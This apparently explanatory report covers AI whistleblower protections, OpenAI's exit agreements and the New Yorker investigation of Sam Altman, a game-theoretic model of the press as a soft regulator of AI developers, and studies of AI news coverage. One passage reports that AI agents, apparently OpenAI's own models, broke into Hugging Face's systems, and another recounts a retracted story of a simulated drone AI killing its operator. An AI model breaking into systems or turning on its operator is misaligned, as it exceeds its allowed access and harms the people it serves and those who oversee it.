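General federal laws protect people who report particular offences, such as securities fraud, but are less useful to someone who thinks a model is dangerous and can't name a law the company has broken. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to fill this gap. MeriTalk lists two more Republicans and three Democrats as co-sponsors. Under the bill, employees could report security flaws and safety failures to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. If the company retaliated, they could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

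Senator Chuck Grassley's office justified the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by citing the "chilling effect" of AI companies' severance and confidentiality agreements (*Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). His office later announced that 22 groups had written in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. The bill had been in that committee for more than a year when LegisLetter last updated its page on 5 June 2026.

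California has gone further with SB 53, its law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developers to retaliate against employees who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers about a catastrophic danger. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks. A software engineer who discovers the same danger would have to rely on more general laws.

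Neither the federal bill nor SB 53 covers an employee who gives documents to a newspaper. The European Union's whistleblower directive does protect some people who go public after the authorities fail to act. It was due to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026, but most employees of frontier developers work in the United States.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike left the company. The two had led its team on controlling very advanced AI. People wondered whether they had resigned in protest, but hardly anyone who had worked at OpenAI would say. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, explained why in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). She had obtained the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff, which barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Pixel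 Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her explanation that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The arrangement had stayed hidden because former employees couldn't explain their silence.

Her article appeared on 17 May. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that it was already changing its exit documents. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote, as Business Insider reported. He also said he had not known about the threat to take back equity but should have.

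Piper published a second article on 22 May, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Together they revealed how OpenAI had put pressure on people who left:

- Incorporation papers for the company that handled OpenAI's equity gave it very wide power over former employees' holdings. Altman had signed them on 10 April 2023.
- A letter told departing employees they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units, OpenAI's form of equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed it.
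- The agreement they had to sign contained the promises of silence.
- In two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

A California employment lawyer told Vox that for a company to threaten to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggest Altman did know. They make his denial harder to believe, but a chief executive can sign incorporation papers without reading every clause or knowing how the personnel department uses them. The evidence against Kwon is stronger, because the letter he signed states the threat in plain language. In a message to staff that also leaked, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay. Piper sets this apology beside Kwon's signature in a passage quoted by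 the blogger Hasnain.

Besides apologising, OpenAI told former employees in a memo, which CNBC reported on that week, that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement promises unless those promises were mutual. Confidentiality agreements remained, and when a group of current and former employees publicly criticised OpenAI in June, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that such agreements still limited what they could reveal. One of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign the exit agreement, so his freedom to speak did not depend on Piper's articles.

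The reporting very likely caused the change. The provision had been in place for five years, and OpenAI announced it was backing down a day after the first article. By Kwon's account, the company had noticed the provision in April, so it might have dropped it anyway. But by the time Piper published, it had evidently not told former employees, who were the people who needed to know.

### The board's dispute with Altman

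The second investigation goes back to 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it and gave little further explanation. Staff revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within about five days. Two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. In March 2024 the board announced that it had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Greg Brockman were the right leaders, according to Fortune (2024). Toner and McCauley responded in *The Economist* that Altman had fostered a "toxic culture of lying". New board members Bret Taylor and Larry Summers rejected this, citing the dozens of interviews WilmerHale had conducted, according to the AI news site The Decoder. OpenAI never published a report of the review, so outsiders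 couldn't judge who was right.

### The *New Yorker* investigation

On 6 April 2026 *The New Yorker* published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", an article of more than 16,000 words by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow had helped to expose the film producer Harvey Weinstein's sexual abuse, and Marantz is a staff writer at the magazine. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow said they had spent a year and a half on the article, interviewed more than 100 people and obtained more than 200 pages of documents connected with a close colleague of Altman's.

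Two collections of documents stand out. In 2023, Sutskever gathered about seventy pages of internal messages to persuade the board that Altman and Brockman shouldn't run OpenAI. He concluded that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any mental task a person can). Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, kept private notes in which he wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Both men later ran competitors of OpenAI, but they wrote these criticisms while they worked there or around that time, so the documents are better evidence than anything they might say now.

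Altman cooperated, speaking to Farrow more than a dozen times, including for the final fact-check. His cooperation made the article harsher, if anything. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* points out that many of the most critical details came from Altman himself, including his remark that his "vibes" don't match traditional AI safety thinking. An OpenAI representative answered "That's not, like, a thing" when the reporters asked to interview researchers on existential safety.

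The table lists some of the main allegations, as Mowshowitz quotes or summarises them.

| Allegation | Evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Altman denied that a contract with Microsoft contained a clause, until Amodei read it aloud | Amodei's account | Altman doesn't remember this |
| OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team and gave it 1–2% | Four people who worked on or closely with the team | OpenAI denies reserving the better hardware for profitable work |
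| Executives considered making governments compete to fund OpenAI, for fear of being left behind | Several participants and documents from the time | Brockman says he wasn't serious; OpenAI says it was one idea of many |
| OpenAI recorded a director's vote against its new corporate structure as an abstention | Notes from the time | OpenAI produced minutes showing an abstention and says several employees recall one |
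| Altman secretly agreed with Brockman and Sutskever to resign if both asked him to | All three confirm the pact | Altman disputes the description; Brockman calls it informal and "purely altruistic" |
| Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a vast AGI project, and never supplied proof | Accounts of the meetings | Altman doesn't recall putting it quite that way |

These vary a good deal in strength. Nobody disputes that the pact existed, only what it meant. In the dispute over the vote, two sets of records conflict. "I don't remember" is not a denial, but an honest person might say it about a meeting seven years ago.

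Farrow and Marantz also reported that the WilmerHale review had focused on possible crimes and ended in oral briefings. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received a briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members told the reporters that the doubts might require another investigation.

The authors acknowledge that they have no single decisive piece of evidence. Marantz told WNYC Studios that if Sutskever's memos had contained a simple smoking gun, everyone would have known about it long before. They describe a pattern of incidents, many of them trivial. For example, colleagues thought Altman had claimed to be a champion table-tennis player, then found that he was one of the worst in the office. Altman said the claim was probably a joke.

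Agreement among a hundred people about Altman is weaker evidence if they have spent years comparing stories about him. Farrow found a lot of false material circulating when he looked into rumours about Altman's private life. After months of checking, he and Marantz found no evidence for the worst rumours. Farrow said that Altman's rivals were pushing the rumours hard, and that some of the dossiers came from intermediaries whom Musk had paid. The reporters rejected this material, which is a good reason to take what they kept more seriously.

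Readers disagreed about the article. Mowshowitz, who has criticised Altman for years, found it mostly fair but thought it sometimes made ordinary things look suspicious. The blog post *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026) dismisses it as a rehash of the 2023 complaint, full of "personality quirks and office drama". Farrow did not conclude that Altman was a villain. He thinks Altman usually believes what he is saying when he says it, and attributes the trouble to a strong wish to please people and avoid conflict.

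### The attack on Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April, four days after the article appeared, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside.

That afternoon, Altman published a reply to both the article and the attack. He called the article "incendiary" and wrote that someone had warned him the day before that it was making things more dangerous for him. He had dismissed the warning, and now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*.

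He also conceded part of the criticism, saying he was "not proud of being conflict-averse" or of how he had handled the dispute with the old board, and he apologised to people he had hurt. He didn't answer the allegations one by one. He later withdrew the word "incendiary", calling it a "bad word choice" after a "tough day".

There is little evidence that the article provoked the attack. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) describes a document police found on the suspect that discussed "our impending extinction" and attacked the executives of several AI companies. About two years earlier, he had joined an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that wants to halt AI development. His fear of AI was therefore older than the article, which is mainly about whether Altman tells the truth. The article could still have affected his timing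 or choice of target, but nothing in the court papers that Lozano and Oyekanmi describe suggests that it did.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed a different group, the "doomers" who warn that AI could wipe out humanity, and said that such ideas "do have consequences". Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, blamed a book by two people in that group. The technology blog om.co (2026) accused Lehane of behaving like the political operative he used to be.

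Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* makes the best reply to Lehane, though its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Altman himself wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he signed a statement comparing the risk to nuclear war, so journalists did not have to invent the fear. Wright accepts that harsh words can make violence more likely even when the speaker bears no blame for it. But he argues that anyone tracing causes should also count the money AI executives spend to defeat regulation, because that spending can convince frightened people that peaceful politics won't work.

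This reply works better against Lehane than against Altman's first complaint, which was about his own safety, not who had started the argument. Still, reporters could hardly investigate any powerful person if they had to withhold anything that might anger a stranger.

### What followed at OpenAI

Altman kept his job. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the old investigation or announced the new one that some board members had mentioned. At the end of April, Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that there was little chance of another dismissal and that the new board was pressing the company harder for returns to investors. According to Wright, *The Wall Street Journal* reported growing talk among OpenAI's stakeholders of replacing Altman, but the article was about his financial conflicts of interest.

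Musk's trial then put many of the same allegations before a jury. Toner and McCauley testified about the dismissal, and former colleagues, under oath, called Altman a liar. He answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May after two hours. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found he had sued too late. It therefore never decided whether he was right. Reuters' *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars* (2026) quotes a trial lawyer who said the verdict had removed the largest legal threat to OpenAI's share offering.

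CNBC's August poll of young Americans can't show whether the article damaged trust in Altman, because no earlier poll seems to have included the same question.

### Why one story changed a rule and the other did not remove a chief executive

OpenAI could make the change Piper's articles implied by deleting some clauses and sending an email. By Altman's account, the company had never used its power to take back equity, so it lost little by giving it up. The evidence was in documents the company had written and its executives had signed. OpenAI had wronged its own current and former staff, and it needed their goodwill to hire. Altman could also side with the critics by saying that he hadn't known.

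Altman had none of these options in 2026, because the complaint was about him. The obvious remedy was to dismiss him or supervise him much more closely. The old board had full legal authority to dismiss him, but its attempt failed because staff and investors wanted him back, and people reading an article have no power that the board lacked.

Whether a company changes course may therefore depend more on its staff than on how narrow the story is. Executives dropped the plan to make governments compete after several employees talked about quitting, years before any reporter wrote about the plan. One critic of the plan told *The New Yorker* that Altman always gave more weight to losing staff than to the danger of war between great powers.

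The *New Yorker* article also contains narrow complaints that OpenAI could have fixed quickly, by commissioning a written account of the 2024 review or publishing how much computing power its safety researchers get. It apparently did neither, even though the complaints were specific and fixable, perhaps because these remedies would have exposed the company to more criticism, whereas changing the exit agreements ended the criticism of them.

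A few months may also be too short a time to judge the longer article's effects. A judgement of character can influence a regulator, an investor or a job applicant years later, even if they never mention where they got it. The Vox articles may even have helped with the reporting for the longer article. By 2026 many former employees no longer had to fear losing their equity if they criticised OpenAI, which could be one reason why more than 100 people talked.

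Both cases concern one company and one chief executive, and they differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference mattered. Both are also famous, and people remember the investigations that caused a stir. A list of every investigation of a frontier developer over several years would help, if it included the changes sought in each and those the company had made three months later. It would still miss the practices that companies quietly drop after a reporter's first phone call.

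## Can press scrutiny make developers safer without regulation?

OpenAI rewrote its exit agreements after a news story, though no regulator had told it to. The press acted as a soft regulator, meaning one that changes a company's behaviour through reputation rather than legal force. One success doesn't show that the press can do this for a whole industry. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out when it could. In the model, the outcome depends on how accurate the reporting is, what it costs to read, and what safety costs the developer.

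### A game between developers and users

The researchers used evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that biologists also use to study how behaviour spreads among animals. Players in these games don't plan ahead. Strategies that do better than average become more common, as if players copied whoever was doing well.

In each round, one user meets one developer. The developer makes a safe or an unsafe product, and the user can't tell which. Some users adopt every product, some refuse every product, and others follow a news outlet's recommendation. Good media investigate developers and usually judge them correctly, but following them costs the user something, such as the price of a subscription. Bad media are free but don't investigate, so their advice is no better than a coin toss.

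| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Developer's benefit when a user adopts its product | 4 |
| C | Developer's extra cost of making a safe product | 1 |
| V | User's benefit from adopting a safe product | 4 |
| H | User's loss from adopting an unsafe product | 8 |
| M | User's cost of following good media | 1 |
| q | Probability that good media judge a developer correctly | 0.9 |

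The example values are ten times values the researchers used in their simulations, which makes the arithmetic easier and doesn't affect the comparisons. The payoffs are as follows.

| User's strategy | User gets, safe product | User gets, unsafe product | Safe developer gets | Unsafe developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | −C | 0 |
| Adopt everything | V | −H | B − C | B |
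| Follow bad media | ½V | −½H | ½B − C | ½B |
| Follow good media | qV − M | −(1 − q)H − M | qB − C | (1 − q)B |

The results depend mainly on the bottom row. When a user follows good media, a safe developer makes a sale only if the outlet judges it correctly, which happens with probability q, so it earns qB on average, minus the cost of safety. An unsafe developer makes a sale only if the outlet gets it wrong, which happens with probability 1 − q.

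### How accurate the press has to be

Suppose that every user follows good media. Safety then pays if

qB − C > (1 − q)B

which simplifies to

(2q − 1)B > C

With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one only if 2q − 1 exceeds 0.25, so the outlet's accuracy, q, must exceed 0.625. At 90% accuracy, the safe developer earns 2.6 and the unsafe one 0.4. At 60%, they earn 1.4 and 1.6, so the unsafe developer does better even though the outlet is right more often than not.

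Real audiences are less attentive than this condition assumes. Users who adopt everything, refuse everything or follow bad media treat safe and unsafe developers alike, which gives developers no reason to be safe. If only some users follow good media, the left side of the condition is multiplied by their share. For developers to be better off being safe, just over 31% of users must follow good media if it is 90% accurate, and more than 62% if it is 70% accurate.

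The condition also means that, even if reporting were perfect and everyone read it, a developer would never adopt a precaution that cost more than its users were worth to it. Press pressure should therefore work best on problems that are cheap to fix, and the successes that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues list fit this pattern. In May 2024 Google's AI search feature suggested putting glue in pizza sauce, the story went viral, and Google adjusted the feature. In 2019 *The Guardian* reported that Apple's contractors were listening to confidential recordings from its voice assistant, Siri. Apple apologised and began asking users to opt in. Neither change can have cost much compared with what the products earned. Delaying a frontier model for six months would cost far more, so under the same condition there is much less reason to expect press coverage to bring that about.

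In this model, a bigger benefit from adoption makes safety more attractive, whereas in the earlier example about costly signals it tempted careless companies to pass themselves off as careful. The results differ because developers in this model cannot deceive the press, so q stays the same however much money is at stake. A real developer with billions of dollars at stake could spend money on making reporters less accurate.

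### Why users stop paying for good media

Following good media also has to be worth the cost to users. With the example values, a user who follows good media gains 2.6 on average from meeting a safe developer and loses 1.8 from meeting an unsafe one. A user who adopts everything gains 4 from a safe developer and loses 8 from an unsafe one.

If every developer is safe, a user who adopts every product earns 4. A user who follows good media earns 2.6, because they pay 1 for the news and miss the one safe product in ten that the outlet wrongly warns against. Users would therefore soon stop paying for the news.

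Following good media is the best strategy for users only when between about 41% and 82% of developers are safe. Above 82%, users do better by adopting every product. Below 41%, even good media let through too many unsafe products, and users do better by refusing them all. Following bad media is never the best strategy, because it always yields exactly half the gain or loss of adopting everything.

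This produces a cycle that never settles at full safety. When many users follow good media, developers become safe. Users then stop paying attention, which lets unsafe developers exploit them, and users return to good media after being harmed.

The users who adopt everything are free riders, because they benefit from the pressure that other people's subscriptions put on developers. As a result, good journalism will have fewer paying readers than would be best for users as a group.

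*Trust or Check?* (2026) presents a related model in which the same user and developer meet repeatedly, and a user who trusts a developer checks on it less often. In the model, how hard it is to check strongly affects whether developers stay safe. If checking is too hard, developers can shift more and more risk onto their users.

### What the simulations found

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues first calculated how a very large population would change over time. Cooperation broke down when safety cost more than about 2.5 or good media cost more than about 3.5. These figures are converted to the scale of the example, where adoption is worth 4 to the developer. Cooperation required more accuracy as either cost rose.

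The result also depended on the share of developers that were safe at the start. In one pair of simulations, safety cost 2 and good media cost 0.5. The population went into a lasting cycle when that share was 50%, but when it was 45%, every developer ended up unsafe and every user refused to buy. No developer gains by becoming safe on its own at that point, because it would pay for safety and still sell nothing.

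The payoffs explain why five percentage points could matter so much. With safety at 2, developers do better by being safe only if more than 62% of users follow good media, and both simulations seem to have started with only a quarter doing so. Safe developers therefore became rarer at first. The outcome depended on whether enough users switched to good media before too few safe developers were left to make switching worthwhile.

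The researchers then tried 1,172,286 starting points, and 38.6% of them ended in collapse. Nobody knows which starting point resembles the AI industry, so 38.6% isn't the probability that press scrutiny will fail in reality.

They also report an average cooperation rate of 0.54. This averages the share of developers who make safe products and the share of users who adopt. Users who adopt unsafe products count as cooperating, so the figure doesn't mean that 54% of products were safe. The rate would be 0.5 even if every product were unsafe, as long as every user adopted one.

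A second set of simulations followed 100 individual users and 50 developers who occasionally switched strategy at random. These populations could recover even from a complete collapse, but only if a developer behaved safely for a while when it was unprofitable and some users noticed.

### What the model leaves out

The model counts only harm to the person who uses the product, such as bad medical advice or a leaked conversation. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover copyright violations, biased decisions about minorities or political polarisation. It also leaves out the dangers that frontier developers warn about most. If an AI system helps someone attack a power grid, the victims may never have used it, and its satisfied customers have no selfish reason to stop using it. The press can therefore inform those customers perfectly without protecting anyone else.

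The model also depends on users being able to refuse AI, but most British adults in the King's College London survey thought they would struggle to avoid it. A company whose staff use one developer's tools all day can't easily switch after each critical article either.

Other omissions make the press look weaker than it is. Real developers also answer to investors, recruits and employees, so they may back down, as OpenAI did over its exit agreements, even if no user leaves.

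The outlets in the model don't make decisions. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, gave them a choice in a related model that also includes regulators. A commentator gains in reputation from a correct recommendation and loses from a wrong one. Commentators who pay to investigate are always right, while those who don't are wrong with some fixed probability. If users follow the recommendations, it follows from the payoffs that investigating is worthwhile when

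probability of being wrong without investigating × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong) > cost of investigating

Suppose the gain and the loss are both 2. An investigation is then worth up to 2 to a commentator who would otherwise be wrong half the time, but only 0.4 to one who would be wrong a tenth of the time. In an industry where most developers are safe, an outlet that approved of all of them would seldom be wrong. It would have little reason to investigate, and good media could then lose reporters as well as readers.

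Balabanova and colleagues also consider a case in which commentators investigate regulators instead of developers, and users adopt a product when the regulator looks effective. This might take less work, since one regulator covers many companies, but it still requires a regulator.

### Two kinds of inaccuracy

No study seems to have measured q for AI journalism. That would require knowing which developers are safe, which is what users want journalists to tell them. Researchers have instead measured what AI coverage is about, whom it quotes and how positive it is.

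People complain both that AI coverage repeats what companies say and that it is alarmist. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues can't distinguish these complaints, because they assume good media are equally likely to misjudge a safe developer and an unsafe one. That assumption is easy to drop, and the table shows what happens without it when everyone follows a single outlet, with a benefit of 4 and a safety cost of 1.

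| Outlet | Safe developers it approves | Unsafe developers it warns against | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 80% | 80% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Trusting | 100% | 60% | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Suspicious | 60% | 100% | 1.4 | 0 |
| Believes every company | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Condemns every company | 0% | 100% | −1.0 | 0 |

In the top three rows, a safe developer earns 1.4 more than an unsafe one. A moderately trusting or suspicious outlet therefore gives developers the same reason to be safe as an even-handed one, although a suspicious outlet deprives users of some good products. In the bottom two rows, a safe developer earns 1 less than an unsafe one. An outlet that condemns every developer or prints every press release gives developers no reason to be safe, because it doesn't reward them for being better than their competitors.

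Press coverage puts pressure on a developer when it names the company and reports what it did, such as switching off its filters, but a general warning that AI is dangerous puts little pressure on any particular developer, even if the warning is true.

### Does coverage repeat company claims?

The evidence on sources partly supports this complaint. CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for communications departments, analysed 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in the first half of 2026. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in this coverage and that theirs was the most positive. In CARMA's survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries, executives were among the least trusted sources on AI and academics were the most trusted. An earlier CARMA study, reported by Marketing-Interactive, found that chief executives did the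 most to promote AI's benefits, at 43%, ahead of academics at 26% and regulators at 20%.

These executives run all kinds of companies, not only AI developers. Journalists can also quote an executive without believing them, as *The New Yorker*'s article on Altman showed.

A reporter who has one day to write about a new model will usually rely on the developer, which has the test results and often the only people who have used the model for long. Independent evaluators may need weeks to test the model. The first articles are therefore the most likely to repeat the company's account, and they probably get more readers than any later correction.

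Some coverage does distinguish between developers. Sanchis found that Anthropic had promoted its safety message for years, but that it caught on only after the company clashed with the US government over military AI and export controls. She concludes that reputation depends more on conduct than on statements. Her report measures how visible Anthropic became, but not whether journalists were right about it.

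### Is coverage slanted towards alarm?

*The Many Morals of AI*, a 2026 paper by Piper and Pearman of McGill University, compares coverage by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The sample contains 8,924 articles about AI from January 2022 to September 2024 and 4,000 other articles from the same outlets. Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to generate a few keywords for each article and its moral, meaning the lesson a reader would take from it.

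North American articles were more likely to carry morals about risk, greed, exploitation and bias, and less likely to carry ones about progress or cooperation. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But coverage in American and Canadian newspapers was slightly more negative on other subjects than on AI, with 41% of those articles negative.

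The share of articles with a cautionary moral differed by 15.1 percentage points between North America and the other regions, and by 5.0 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was. That adjustment may remove too much, since an article about a dangerous chatbot is negative partly because the chatbot is dangerous. The true difference in attitudes to AI could lie anywhere between the two figures.

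The other regions are not a neutral standard either. English-language newspapers in China are largely state-run, and the government there wants AI to succeed, so their positive coverage is weak evidence that North American reporters exaggerate.

Journalists also focus less on apocalyptic risks than the complaint implies. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos sorted harms reported in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 into six categories. Harms to society came first, followed by legal and rights-related harms, unsafe content and effects on how people think. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental ones.

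### The 2026 count of fear and excitement

All of those articles appeared before AI agents broke into real companies' systems. More recent figures come from CARMA's report *Perceptions of AI: Progress Under Pressure*, by Sanchis and Vera Santos, cited in *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026). They cover 3,481 articles published between July and September 2026 by 500 outlets in 44 markets.

In September, fear and concern overtook excitement for the first time, making up 38% of the "emotional signals" CARMA found, compared with 32% for excitement. If the articles were spread evenly over the quarter, this comparison is based on about 1,160 of them.

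| Measure | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive coverage | 57% | 47% | 32% |
| Balanced coverage | 26% | 12% | 32% |
| Coverage framing AI as an opportunity | 72% | not given | 59% |

Positive coverage fell sharply, and balanced articles took up the lost share. Negative and neutral articles together fell from 41% of coverage in the first half of the year to 36% in the third quarter. Coverage became less enthusiastic but not more hostile overall. Balanced coverage halved and then nearly tripled within about a year, so some of the movement probably comes from how CARMA sorted the articles.

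CARMA sells media analysis to companies that worry about their coverage, and Doglu's article appeared on a trade site beside an advertisement for a crisis-communications agency. Both sources have some commercial interest in stories about reputations in trouble.

Doglu attributes much of the change to the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its own models were responsible. Fearful coverage of such an event can be accurate, so a rise in fear is poor evidence of a slant. Reporters spread the main facts, but those facts came from Hugging Face and OpenAI. When a company discloses its own failure, the press has less to uncover.

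Negative press coverage doesn't necessarily make readers trust AI less. Between 2025 and the first half of 2026, negative coverage in CARMA's sample rose from 13% to 28%, while public trust in AI rose from 26% to 30%. Sanchis suggests that people were judging AI by their own use of it. This is a problem for the idea that the press can act as a soft regulator, because that depends on readers acting on what they read.

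### Differences between countries and political camps

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham et al., 2025) compares six countries in more detail. GPT-4o found 36,793 negative effects of AI in 12,385 articles, and the researchers classified them with a standard list of AI risks from MIT. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned each kind of harm. An article can count toward several rows.

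| Type of harm | US | UK | Australia | South Africa | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental | 37.3% | 36.8% | 34.5% | 44.6% | 28.9% | 25.1% |
| Deliberate misuse | 31.1% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 32.5% | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 20.5% | 24.2% | 15.5% | 25.9% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 18.9% | 16.4% | 15.4% |

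Failures of AI systems themselves, the category closest to what frontier developers' safety teams work on, appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones. Overreliance on AI received the least attention everywhere.

The researchers sorted US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-wing outlets covered economic and environmental harm least, in 25.7% of articles, compared with 36.7% for left-wing outlets and 40.2% for those just right of centre. Right-wing outlets covered discrimination most, in 36.1% of articles, compared with 24.9% for left-wing outlets.

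Right-wing and left-wing outlets used the same label for very different complaints. Right-wing outlets objected that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots favoured the left. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. On AI safety, left-wing outlets tended to report that chatbots' safeguards were weak, while right-wing outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control.

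If readers on each political side hear about different failings, a developer can lose the trust of both without knowing how to regain it. For example, fixing Gemini's historical pictures would not reassure someone worried about mortgages. However, only about 460 articles in the sample came from right-wing outlets, and Allaham and colleagues cite an earlier study of British headlines about ChatGPT that found no strong polarisation.

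The sample was also limited to articles that were free to read, 17.5% of those identified. Much of the most expensive reporting on AI companies is behind paywalls, so the sample is a better guide to what casual readers see than to the best work available. That difference is close to the model's distinction between bad and good media.

### A false story about a drone

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its human operator for interfering with its mission. The society published a summary of his talk, and news outlets around the world repeated the story. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, that the scenario was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The society added his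 correction to its summary, and several outlets rewrote their headlines.

The story suited an audience anxious about AI, so it supports the complaint that coverage is alarmist. But reporters got it wrong by trusting an official source, which is the mistake that critics of company-friendly coverage describe. A call to the Air Force before publication would probably have caught the error. Once the story had spread, the correction took about a day because the claim was specific and somebody could deny it, but an exaggerated claim about what a model will be able to do in five years can circulate for much longer.

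### Who pays for critical reporting?

Investigations are expensive, and readers who can benefit from them without paying won't cover the cost. Companies fund some AI journalism, but philanthropists who worry about AI fund more of it, including a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement that plans to spend $10 million.

This money raises the same objection as OpenAI's grants, but with the opposite bias. Donors who think AI could be catastrophic want the public and politicians to agree with them. A reporter whose job depends on such a donor has a reason to find danger and little reason to investigate whether safety groups exaggerate it. Readers may also not know who funds the reporting.

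Defenders of philanthropic funding for journalism can answer that few newsrooms can afford to have someone study one company for a year, and that without philanthropy the easiest money to get comes from the AI companies themselves. Unlike those companies, a philanthropist is usually not the subject of the articles. A reporter's funding also doesn't affect whether a leaked contract is genuine.

This defence works well for individual stories but less well for coverage as a whole. Donors can distort coverage without anyone publishing a false sentence, by paying for ten investigations of one danger and none of another. Readers couldn't check for that bias because it would lie in what was left out. Naming the donor in each funded article would help, as would evidence that funded reporters sometimes embarrass the donor's allies. No study seems to have compared the accuracy of funded and unfunded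 reporting on AI.

Research on the press has similar ties. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge a small grant from the Future of Life Institute for a modelling workshop. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but the grant matters little in this case because anyone can redo the algebra.

### Press scrutiny in other industries

Economists have better data on older industries. Simply comparing companies with and without press coverage would be misleading, because misconduct attracts coverage. The best studies therefore look for changes in coverage that were unrelated to the companies' behavior.

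*The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2008) studied Russian companies that had mistreated their shareholders between 1999 and 2002. An investment fund that held shares in some of them lobbied British and American newspapers to report the abuses. The researchers wanted to know whether shareholders could increase coverage this way, and whether the coverage changed anything.

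The fund's lobbying increased coverage, and coverage in the British and American press made companies more likely to reverse an abuse. Newspapers might have chosen abuses that companies were about to reverse anyway. To rule this out, the researchers used the shares the fund already owned at the start of the period. Those holdings affected which companies it later complained about, but the fund had bought them before the abuses took place.

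This method works only if the fund's ownership affected the outcome solely through the press. An angry shareholder can also sue or lobby officials privately, so some of the effect may be due to those efforts. The fund was also acting in its own interest, as Altman's rivals were when they passed stories to reporters. Self-interested sources can still help correct real abuses if reporters check what they say.

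The Russian study also found that coverage worked partly by damaging companies' reputations abroad and partly by pushing regulators to act. Only the reputational damage counts as soft regulation.

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) note in *When the local newspaper leaves town* that local newspapers in the United States lost nearly half their circulation over two decades, and that many closed. The researchers tracked rule-breaking at local facilities of large listed companies and found that violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2% after the local newspaper closed. These increases appeared within three years, according to the Rotterdam School of Management, where one of the researchers works.

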